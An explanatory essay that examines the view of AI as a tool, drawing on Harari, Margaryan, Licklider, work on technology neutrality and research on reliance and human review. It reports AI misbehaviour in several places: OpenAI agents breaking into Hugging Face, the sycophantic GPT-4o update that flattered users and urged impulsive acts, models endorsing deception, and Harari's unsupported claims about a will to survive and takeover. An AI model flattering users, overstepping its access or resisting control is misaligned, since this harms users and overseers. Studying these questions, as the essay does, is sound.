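# Treating AI as a tool: safe and effective use, and the case that AI is something else

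## What it means to treat AI as a tool

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people used to think required human intelligence, such as answering questions, recognising images or writing software. Many people who build, sell, regulate or use these systems call AI a tool. The *tool view* is that AI is an instrument of human purposes, and that its safety depends mainly on how people build it into their work and use it. People who take this view try to make AI safe in the same way as cars or scalpels, through training, checking, rules for use, and a person who answers for the result. The rival *difference-in-kind view* is that AI is, or soon will be, unlike earlier technology in ways that good use practices cannot manage.

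### Models, chatbots and agents

Most of the current argument is about large language models. These are programs that take in a text and compute how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT produces all its replies this way.

Programmers do not write the rules behind these choices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, developers run very large amounts of data through a network of connected nodes. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, and over many rounds the network picks up patterns. A model trained this way can summarise a contract, write verse and repair a spreadsheet formula, so there is no single purpose against which to judge it as a tool.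 Since even its developers understand its inner workings poorly, they have to test it to find out what it can do. The experts warn that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. They also call present abilities "jagged" because a system may do well on a very hard examination and fail at something basic.

A chatbot is a model that people use through a conversation window. The user types, the model replies, and nothing else happens until the user acts on the reply. An AI agent is a model that someone has given the software and permissions to open files, browse the web, send email or run code, for example. The model proposes an action, the surrounding program carries it out and feeds the result back, and the model proposes the next one. This repeats until the task is finished, without a human choosing each step. If a user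 wants to fly to Lisbon, a chatbot will suggest flights, while an agent with access to a credit card can buy the ticket.

The difference between chatbots and agents matters a lot when AI is treated as a tool. A user can always check a chatbot's output before it has consequences, but has less time, or none, to check what an agent does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates agents as the greater risk because people find it harder to step in before a failure does harm.

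An AI system's power to act is separate from how humanlike it seems, though the two are easy to confuse. At a September 2026 Harvard panel, covered in Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?*, Amit Goldenberg of Harvard Business School placed AI on a continuum from "a tool, like autocorrect" to a full agent with a name and a personality. But a system can have plenty of personality and no permissions, like a companion chatbot, or wide permissions and no personality. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and the employer of another speaker on the panel. The agents' access mattered in that incident, not how humanlike they seemed.

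Three parties are involved in putting AI to use. The developer is the company that makes the system, such as OpenAI or Google. The deployer is the organisation that applies it to a task, such as a bank that adds a chatbot to its customer service. The user is the person who operates it. A freelance translator who pays for her own subscription is both deployer and user. The tool view places most of the burden on deployers and users, although the developer has already decided what the system can do, what it refuses and when it changes.

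### Competitor, collaborator or tool

*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) distinguishes three common lines of argument in the public debate about AI. Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, wrote it in response to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent and not a tool.

In the first framing, AI is a *competitor* that displaces human workers, creativity and eventually power. Margaryan places Harari's remark in this category and links the framing to transhumanism, the movement to improve human bodies and minds through technology. The category is broad enough to include both an illustrator worried about her fees and a theorist of superintelligence, though the illustrator doesn't have to accept transhumanist premises to worry.

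In the second, AI is a *collaborator*. People stay involved, and writers speak of hybrid intelligence or human-AI teams. Margaryan objects that collaboration requires partners of similar status who can act on intentions and bear moral responsibility, and that current AI systems are not such partners.

The third is AI as a *tool*, with the human "at the helm". Margaryan relies on a definition of an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and that regulates and reflects on its own conduct. She writes that machines are currently not capable of this. Her conclusion follows if one accepts the definition, but it does not fully answer Harari, who used "agent" to mean something that makes decisions and comes up with new ideas by itself. A system with no self-reflection could still take actions that its user did not foresee and would not have approved. Margaryan still sees reason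 for caution when AI is treated as a tool, because people can become too dependent on tools as well.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) was an early and influential proposal for dividing work between people and computers. J. C. R. Licklider recorded his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours recalculating six sets of experimental results so that he could compare them, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He proposed that computers do this "routinizable" work, while people set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and judge the results. People would also deal with rare situations for which the machine had no routine.

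Licklider did not intend this as an argument for treating computers as tools, though it reads like one. He distinguished his symbiosis from "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed for an arrangement in which the machine only extends the human arm or eye. He wanted a closer partnership, which is why Margaryan discusses him under collaboration. Her quotation of his sentence about goals and criteria places the computers "under ultimate human control", but Licklider's own sentence contains no such promise. He also described a less desirable arrangement, in which automation falls short and the remaining people do whatever engineers could not get the machine to do. He did not expect the partnership to be permanent. People would supply the goals "at least in the early years", but he was ready to concede "dominance" in thinking to machines alone in the distant future. He guessed that the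 period of partnership might last 15 years, or 10, or 500.

### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Licklider's time limit points to an ambiguity in the sentence "AI is a tool", which can describe present systems, predict what future systems will be like, or prescribe how people should treat AI, whatever it might otherwise become. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish these three claims in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they argue that AI is "normal technology" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They then assert all three, calling AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of".

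Each claim needs different evidence. To support the description of AI as a tool, researchers have to observe particular systems in particular settings. They need to know how often the output is wrong, whether users notice, whether an agent keeps to its instructions, and whether anyone can stop it when it does not. This evidence quickly becomes outdated. A careful 2023 study of people using a chatbot cannot establish that a 2026 agent is a tool, though it may still tell us a lot about people.

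The prediction requires trends, an explanation of what drives them, and forecasts specific enough to be proven wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor reason mainly from the history of earlier technologies. They describe what they consider the median outcome without attaching probabilities to it, and say they have tried to make predictions that will later show whether AI is behaving like normal technology. A reader can accept their description of current systems but reject their forecast.

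The prescription to treat AI as a tool rests partly on values, because someone has to argue that people ought to keep making the decisions themselves. It also rests on facts about whether they can do so and what they would have to give up. The prescription neither follows from the description of AI as a tool nor depends on it. A regulator may conclude that some agents already behave unlike any earlier tool, and for that reason want law and design to make them behave like tools.

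Much of the disagreement looks different once we ask whether a speaker is describing AI, prescribing how people should treat it, or forecasting what it will become. Margaryan's title is a description, which she limits in the text with the word "currently". In the same passage she prescribes that AI "should remain firmly under human control". She makes no forecast, so a reader can accept everything she writes about the systems of 2025 without learning what those of 2030 will be like. Licklider also wanted people to direct the machines of the near future, but he expected that one day they would no longer do so.

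### How people describe AI

In ordinary speech, even professionals mix these claims together. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. One of the main debates it identifies ranges from seeing AI as a passive tool to seeing it as a humanlike coworker. An interviewee given the name Sergio dismissed the coworker idea as mostly marketing, "at least so far and at least maybe in the future", which combines a description with a tentative prediction. Another, Deepak, had decided to keep humanlike conversation for humans, which is a prescription for himself. A researcher at a leading laboratory held neither view. He thought that even very advanced AI would be fundamentally nonhuman, with no overarching goal and no point of view that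 a person could imagine having. As his answer illustrates, showing that AI is unlike a person does not establish that it is like a hammer.

Among the general public, AI increasingly means chatbots. In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and asked what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, compared with 8% for robots and science fiction. Yet 51% of adults did not use chatbots, and only 18% were very or extremely confident in their ability to use them. These low rates of use and confidence are a concern if the safety of AI depends on skilled users.

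Pollsters have also asked the public to choose between positions close to the two rival views. In Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?*, a survey of June 2025, 49% of US adults called AI "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use for their benefit. Another 49% called it "very different" from earlier advances and a threat. The question combined novelty with threat, so respondents who expected AI to be both unprecedented and beneficial had no answer to choose. In 2026, Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become less favourable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

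Open questions avoid the bundling. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They surveyed about 1,000 people a month in twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. After discarding answers that a chatbot had probably written, they had 11,790 metaphors, which they grouped into 20 types, first with software and then by hand. Tools (from hammers to calculators) and brains each made up 10%, search engines 9%, assistants 8%, friends 2%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%. "Tool" was one of the most common answers. Nine in ten people gave a different one, though many of those answers (a search engine, a computer, a library) are also things people use.

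Cheng and colleagues also tracked how people's metaphors for AI changed over time. To measure how humanlike a metaphor was, they had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". By this measure, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% over the period. The warmth of the metaphors rose by 41%, while the competence they implied fell by 8%. Assistants, teachers and friends became more common, and computers and search engines less common, while the share of tools showed no significant trend. People who chose warm metaphors also trusted AI more, and the researchers suggest that "tool" would often be more accurate and would encourage a more appropriate level of trust. That is plausible, but they surveyed different people each month and each person only once, so their data can't show whether the choice of metaphor affects trust or the reverse. The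 last responses also date from August 2024, when few respondents are likely to have used an agent.

The word "tool" may not have much effect by itself. Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, examined the titles and abstracts of 366 publications on generative AI in higher education. He sorted them by how they mainly present AI and counted how often a term for AI came shortly before a verb of action, as in "ChatGPT generates feedback".

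| AI presented mainly as | Publications | AI-action verbs per 100 publications |
|---|---|---|
| Tool (an aid or object of use) | 146 | 119.2 |
| Proxy (does work expected of the student) | 46 | 89.1 |
| Interlocutor (tutor, partner) | 48 | 87.5 |
| Infrastructure (part of policy and governance) | 126 | 75.4 |

The texts that call AI a tool are thus the ones that describe AI as doing the most. This is probably because, as Poudyal suggests, describing a tool largely means listing what it can do. The exact figures deserve caution because a single author devised and applied the categories, the counting rule is mechanical and misses negations, and the rates are per publication, so longer abstracts would raise them. Still, the gap between "tool" and the rest is wide enough to take seriously.

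His other counts concern who is responsible for the result. Across all 366 texts, AI was the most frequently named actor, with 2,050 mentions, but no sentence made it responsible for anything. The texts mostly described students as the ones knowing, judging and verifying. Of 166 statements that somebody must or should do something, 33 named nobody in particular. Developers, who decide how the systems behave, appeared 25 times. An author can therefore call AI a tool and describe it as doing most of the work without saying who is responsible for using it.

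So calling AI a tool settles very little, and the tool view should be judged by what users, deployers and developers do in practice and whether it works. How far can using AI well make it safe and useful?

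## What makes something a tool, and whether tools are neutral

Good use can make a thing safe only if the user has certain kinds of control over it. A person using a hammer has all of them. The user decides what the hammer is for, it does nothing unless someone operates it, its effects follow predictably from the swing, and the user can stop. Each of these features can serve as a test of whether something is a tool, and a thing can pass some of the tests but fail others.

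### Four tests of a tool

Everyday definitions of a tool tend to leave out control. *AI is not "just a tool"* (2026), a post on the software blog Brett Codes, defines a tool as something people make or adapt "to accomplish specific tasks", which covers a power drill and arguably a guide dog. The blogger introduces control when comparing drills with chatbots. If a drill occasionally turned the wrong way, the blogger argues, it would count as broken and its owner would repair it or stop using it, but people keep using chatbots that sometimes make mistakes. The blogger concedes in a footnote that something that works by probabilities can still be a tool.

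The tests give different results across seven cases. The last is a coding agent, an AI agent that writes, runs and repairs software.

| | User supplies the purpose | Does nothing unless operated | Effects predictable | User can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | Within its range | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft autopilot | Yes | No, once engaged | Mostly | Yes, if the crew notices in time |
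| Working dog | Partly | No | Partly | Usually, by command |
| Hired contractor | Partly | No | Partly | Yes, at a price |
| Chatbot | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coding agent | Mostly | No, once started | No | Yes, if someone is watching |

A thermostat set to 19 degrees can turn the heating on at four in the morning, while the whole household is asleep. People still consider it a tool, because anyone who knows the setting and the temperature of the room can predict what it will do. An autopilot does much more by itself, continually adjusting the aircraft's controls to hold the height and heading that the crew has chosen. Pilots sometimes misread which mode it is in, and airlines respond with training and clearer displays, which is how people usually respond to problems with tools.

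Unlike a thermostat, a chatbot does nothing until someone sends a message, and the user can close the window at any time. It is also less predictable than a thermostat, and nobody can work out its reply from the question, because the program picks each word by probability and can answer the same question in different ways. This is tolerable as long as the user reads the answer before acting on it. A coding agent is just as unpredictable, but once started it runs on its own, as a thermostat does. The user can stop it but may not know there is a reason to, and stopping it does not restore the files it has deleted.

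A dog has aims of its own and can still be safe to use. A sheepdog herds because breeders selected dogs that liked herding, and it may want to chase a rabbit instead. Yet dogs can guide blind people through traffic after long training of both dog and person.

The contractor's results are similar to the coding agent's, but most people would be more willing to let the contractor work unsupervised. The four tests measure control, and where control over a person is weak, accountability makes up for some of it. A contractor can sign an agreement, refuse a dangerous job and pay for damage, and clients rely on this when they cannot watch the work. An agent has no money or reputation to lose, so accountability has to come from the people and companies around it.

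Several of the coding agent's results also depend on its setup. A company can require a person to approve every command, or it can remove that safeguard by giving the same model standing permission to act without asking. This gives the tool view some support, because deployers can decide how tool-like a system is.

Western law has traditionally sorted everything into things and persons. Ning and Ding (*Beyond Tools and Persons*, 2026) propose three tiers for AI systems and robots, based on how deeply a system engages in computing, in the physical world, in human relationships and in setting its own goals. They would treat industrial robot arms and diagnostic programs as advanced tools under stricter product liability. Companion robots and AI tutors would bring duties of care, because people grow attached to them. A future system with deep engagement in all four respects might receive a limited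 legal personality like that of a company. Regulators would repeat the assessment over time, since a robot bought for cleaning can become an old person's main companion without any technical change.

Reassessment is a good idea because a label fixed at the point of sale would not reflect such changes. But the scheme gives priority to relationships, so it seems to put a coding agent that nobody is fond of in the lowest tier, among the advanced tools, however much damage its permissions allow. Ning and Ding also suggest protecting companion systems against "arbitrary deactivation". That would weaken the user's ability to stop the system, which is the control people most need when they cannot predict what it will do.

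### Harari's knife and Margaryan's reply

Yuval Harari thinks that AI has left the class of tools altogether. He put the argument compactly at Davos in January 2026, in a session that Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) transcribes. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A tool leaves the decision about its use to a person. Someone can use a knife to cut salad or to commit murder, and the choice is theirs.
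2. AI can make such decisions by itself.
3. Anything that makes such decisions by itself is an agent.
4. Therefore AI is an agent, and not just another tool.

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine, Harari describes every earlier technology as a tool that people decided how to use. People chose what to print on the press and which cities to bomb with the atom bomb.

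Thermostats are a problem for Harari's claim that earlier technology left every decision to people. If switching on the heating counts as a decision, the claim is false. If it doesn't, Harari has to explain what more AI does. He could answer that AI has a wider range of possible actions, since a thermostat follows one rule that its owner can state, while nobody can list beforehand everything a coding agent might do with a computer and an internet connection. He also says that AI can "learn and change by itself", but this is less true of most present systems, because a model's weights normally stay fixed until its developer trains it again.

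The premise that AI decides has a similar difficulty. Harari's examples in the interview include an AI that decides whether a bank gives someone a loan. People at the bank chose to automate lending, bought the software and set the cut-off, but none of them considered this particular applicant. Harari is right about the individual case, which is the one the applicant cares about, but the bank can still change the policy.

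In Davos, Harari illustrated the danger of agents with a story he described as part myth and part history. Vortigern, king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it over. Harari said that leaders who want AI to fight their wars do not consider that it could take power from them too.

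The mercenaries, however, wanted land. Harari says they revolted because they had "a mind of their own", though earlier in the same talk he says that AIs have neither a body nor a mind. The story depends on the mercenaries having aims that competed with their employer's, and the argument about the knife doesn't show that AIs have such aims. Harari says AI agents have been shown to be capable of acquiring a will to survive, but he cites no experiment. His example from finance is more convincing because it requires no such will. AIs might devise a financial system too complex for any human to follow, leaving people in the position of horses, which can see coins change hands when they are sold but don't understand money. People could lose control this way by handing over one task after another to systems with no ambitions.

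Margaryan replies that machines lack forethought, intention and self-reflection. Her use of "agent" depends on what kind of being performs an action, whereas Harari's depends on who selects it. A coding agent that receives a bug report and picks which files to change is an agent in Harari's sense. It may also write a plan first and revise it after a failed test, which looks like forethought and self-correction. To deny that it is an agent in her sense, Margaryan would have to say that such behaviour is not enough without intention, and she does not explain how anyone could tell whether intention is present.

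AI can therefore be an agent in Harari's sense but not in Margaryan's, and both senses are useful in practice. The first helps in deciding how closely to supervise a system, since no person selects each step. The second helps in deciding whom to blame, which depends partly on whether the system could understand what it was doing and answer for it. A system that acts without us and cannot answer for its actions calls for more care than a knife, which does not act on its own, or a contractor, who can be held responsible.

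Margaryan worries not only about dependence on AI but also about the "logic" built into it, which she thinks may reduce people's autonomy and exploit their attention. So she considers AI a tool but doesn't claim it is neutral. People often conflate these two claims in everyday argument.

### Does it only matter how people use it?

In *Stop saying that AI is just a tool* (2025), Frank Elavsky, who researches tool-making, accepts that AI is a tool and that it matters how people use it, but he rejects the idea that nothing else matters. Seat belts save lives whether or not the driver is any good, and cars have made American cities hard to live in without one. Making even a hammer requires people to cut down trees and mine ore, under working conditions that the law has to regulate. What happens during production is a fair objection to the claim that only use matters. But someone could accept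 that objection and still think that a finished hammer favours no particular use, which is the narrower claim philosophers mean by the neutrality of technology.

Few of them defend it explicitly. Heyndels names Joseph Pitt as the clear exception, for his 2014 essay "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". The philosopher Boaz Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. If artifacts contained values in more than a trivial sense, people could identify those values by examining the artifacts. They cannot, so artifacts contain no values, or contain them only trivially. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action, and it is hard to see how a bridge could have a value in this sense.

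Pitt was responding to the political theorist Langdon Winner. In 1980 Winner argued that Robert Moses, the planner of New York's parkways, deliberately made the overpasses on Long Island too low for buses, which kept Black residents who depended on public transport from reaching the beaches. If Winner was right, the overpasses kept a racist policy in effect without anyone having to pass a law or stand guard. Pitt asked where the value was on the blueprint. The blueprint shows the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, he argued, and neither number is a value. He also asked whose values an artifact would contain. The football stadium at Virginia Tech means prestige to the university president, a career to the players and everything good about the university to the students.

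Historians dispute Winner's account of Moses, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument. His simpler example is city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from sleeping on them. Miller's main reply to Pitt is that a value may be present but hard to notice, and that such designs often work because people do not notice them. He also proposes that an artifact embodies a value if it has a function that serves the value, needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and has those features for no other good reason.

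This dispute may not matter for AI safety. Even if Pitt is right that the bench contains no values, a homeless person still can't sleep on it. A design can limit or steer what people do with a thing whether or not the thing contains values, so use isn't all that matters. Defenders of the slogan would have to claim that people with the same intentions get the same results whatever the design, and Pitt's argument does not establish that.

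*Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006) describes how such steering works, using Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour's term "script" for the way an artifact prescribes behaviour. A speed bump slows drivers because it can damage their shock absorbers, so unlike a sign, it also works on drivers who cannot read. Artifacts can also change what people perceive. An ultrasound scan makes it easy to measure a fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome, so expectant parents face a decision they would not otherwise have had. Verbeek concludes that engineers do ethics whenever they design, usually without meaning to.

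But designers do not fully control how people use what they make. Verbeek notes that inventors developed the telephone for people who were hard of hearing, and others turned it into a means of communication for everybody. The same kind of device can also affect people differently. Verbeek has written that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman. But Miller, who carried an M-16 for about three years of non-combat military service, reports that it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts his experience with that of Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger.

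The middle position is that design makes some uses easier than others, but people still choose how to use a thing. Its proponents usually speak of *affordances*, the possibilities for action that a thing offers a particular user. *Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) argues that affordances differ in force, so we can grade them instead of calling an artifact neutral or not. *Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) offers six verbs for grading them: an artifact may request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage or refuse. An email program that puts a large "send" button under a chatbot's draft encourages people to send it unread. One that keeps the button inactive until the user has scrolled to the end discourages this. A chatbot trained to turn down requests for malware refuses that use.

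David Morrow's version of the idea, which John Danaher discusses in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is about costs. Suppose a fake review would be worth £5 to a restaurant owner but would take him half an hour, which he values at £10, so he doesn't write it. If a chatbot reduces the work to one minute, the cost falls to about 33p, and writing the review becomes worthwhile. The owner is no worse a person than before, but across thousands of restaurants there will be more fake reviews, and nobody could predict this by examining the owners' characters.

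### When the same output can be harmless or harmful

A well-known argument about AI models seems to support neutrality. *AI safety is not a model property*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published on AI Snake Oil in March 2024 and still list as foundational to their work, uses phishing as its main example. In phishing, criminals send emails that trick people into opening a malicious page or attachment. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The harmful content is behind the link, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. The only way to ensure that a model refuses phishing emails would be to make it refuse to write emails at all.

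Whether an output does harm depends on facts about the setting, but the model has only the facts that someone gives it, and a person with bad intentions can leave out the ones that matter. The same holds for disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media had about 50 times the effect of false content on vaccine hesitancy. A propagandist could therefore ask a model for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses for phishing.

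The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured agreed. They limit the argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They think it does make sense to study the model when the concern is people relying too much on bad legal or medical advice.

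The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that deciding which takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they don't call work on models useless. Both kinds of work have existed for a long time, mostly in separate communities. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call work on the model "upstream" and work on the system or setting "downstream". Safety engineers traditionally work downstream, assessing a self-driving car against the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet. Researchers on the most advanced AI models mostly work upstream, asking for example whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application.

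The argument that a model lacks the information to recognize misuse is weaker for agents. A chatbot in 2024 had only the email to go on. An agent asked to write the email, build the fake login page and collect the passwords has the relevant facts, so its developer can reasonably train it to refuse. An attacker can still split the job into innocent-looking parts and give them to separate agents, so scanners and blocklists remain necessary.

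### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a chatbot's learned tendency to flatter its users and agree with them, is a hard case for the view that only use matters. It can affect people who have good intentions, and developers can produce it unintentionally.

Sycophancy in chatbots comes largely from the way developers train them to be pleasant and helpful. People compare possible replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. People often prefer to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants gave an argument a better review if the user said he liked it, and they often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. In the human preference data they analysed, agreement with the user's views was among the features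 that made people more likely to prefer a reply.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post by the company, says that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. One of the changes was an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the company's standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

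ChatGPT's users asked the same sorts of questions that weekend as before, for the same sorts of reasons, and got worse answers because OpenAI had changed the model. This is strong evidence against the claim that only use matters. Pitt could reply that a tendency to flatter is not a value, and he might be right, but users would be no better off. Miller's test doesn't easily cover the case, because it covers features that serve a value and have no other justification, and OpenAI had added the thumbs signal to make replies better. The idea of affordances fits best, since it doesn't depend on anyone's intention. The update made it easier for users to feel confirmed in what they already thought, and harder to get an honest opinion.

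Sycophancy, unlike phishing, is also a property of the model. Researchers can measure it by asking different models the same questions. The harm it does still depends on the setting. Undeserved praise for a poem does little harm, but agreeing with someone in a mental health crisis can be dangerous. Families have sued OpenAI over such conversations.

Models remained sycophantic after one update was withdrawn. Myra Cheng, who also led the study of AI metaphors, measured the problem with other colleagues later that year in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got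 a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Participants reported their intentions straight after the conversation, so we don't know from these experiments whether anyone actually failed to apologise.

A careful user can guard against flattery by asking a question without revealing which answer she hopes for, presenting her own essay as a stranger's, or asking for the best case against her plan. She can also ask a second chatbot, though both may flatter her if their developers trained them on similar preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" works badly if the chatbot tends to give way under pressure, because it may change its answer even when the first one was right. Asking for harsh criticism may also lead it to list faults the essay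 doesn't have.

But she could not inspect the training signal or keep the old version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and she could not easily tell from her own conversations alone whether the praise was deserved. Her impression of quality was not a reliable guide, since Cheng's participants preferred the sycophantic replies. The April update was a sudden and crude change, and many users noticed it and complained in public, which helped to get it withdrawn within days. If the model had always been a little too agreeable, users would have had no earlier version to compare it with, and even in April only OpenAI could repair the model.

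## When to rely on an AI's output and how to check it

Even users who cannot retrain a chatbot decide what to do with each of its answers. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A user can easily avoid one kind of mistake by accepting every answer or rejecting every answer. Avoiding both is hard because the user has to tell right answers from wrong ones quickly enough that using the AI is still worth the trouble.

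### Misuse and disuse

In a 1997 review of research on how people work with automated systems, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. A nurse who copies a wrong dose from a chatbot misuses it in this sense, even without meaning any harm. In everyday speech, the word also covers use for harmful purposes, such as having a chatbot write phishing emails. Recent work on chatbots, such as *The Decision to Verify* (2026), uses the plainer words "overreliance" and "underreliance".

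Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and a warning system detects it reliably but also goes off on one in 100 flights without a fault. About ten of every eleven warnings will be false, and crews will learn to ignore the warnings. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, *abuse*, for cases where managers and designers automate work without considering how the people still doing it will perform. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so a user's mistake may result from a manager's or designer's decision.

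Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also say that trust can be more or less specific. This matters a lot for chatbots, whose abilities are so uneven that good summaries are little evidence of good arithmetic.

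*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) gives the example of a driver who follows the GPS even though the route seems wrong. It is a common cause of misuse, but not the only one. A person can check an answer carefully and still accept a mistake because she doesn't know the subject.

All these definitions assume a right answer exists. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) points out that the line between appropriate use and overreliance is much less clear for personal questions, such as whether to end a relationship. What follows applies to questions where someone could, in principle, show that the AI was wrong.

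### What a reviewer adds to accuracy

Many people assume that an AI plus a person who checks it must be more accurate than the AI alone. Whether it is depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *f* the share of those right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules, and *c* the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer both catches and corrects. Then:

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

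The first term counts the right answers that the reviewer keeps, and the second counts the errors that she corrects. If an AI is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer overrules 5% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its errors, the accuracy after review is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, slightly worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 answers, she corrects 40 errors but overrules 45 right answers. If she corrects 70% of the errors instead, accuracy rises to 0.925, which is better than the AI alone.

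The same reviewer can be valuable with a weak AI and harmful with a strong one. Here *f* stays at 0.05 throughout:

| AI alone | After review, c = 0.40 | After review, c = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.785 | 0.875 |
| 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.925 |
| 0.99 | 0.9445 | 0.9475 |

Review raises accuracy only if *c* is greater than *f* × *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrules. If the AI is right 90% of the time, *c* has to be more than nine times *f*. At 99% it has to be more than 99 times *f*, so even a reviewer who corrected every error would lower accuracy if she overruled more than about 1% of the right answers. People probably object less often to an AI that is usually right, but they may also pay less attention, and the remaining errors may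 be harder to spot.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. Suppose the AI approves prescriptions, its errors are dangerous doses, and a pharmacist with the weaker reviewer's rates checks its approvals. For every 40 dangerous doses she stops, she makes 45 unnecessary calls to doctors. Her review lowers accuracy, but any sensible hospital would still want it.

The largest body of evidence on whether people do better with AI is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare results on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.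 People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23), so on average it would have been better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

The average hides a split. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. They illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

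| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

By this formula, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reach 90% on the birds, even if they never overruled a right answer. On the hotel reviews, they were barely better than guessing. If they corrected 40% of the AI's errors there, they must also have overruled about a fifth of its right answers.

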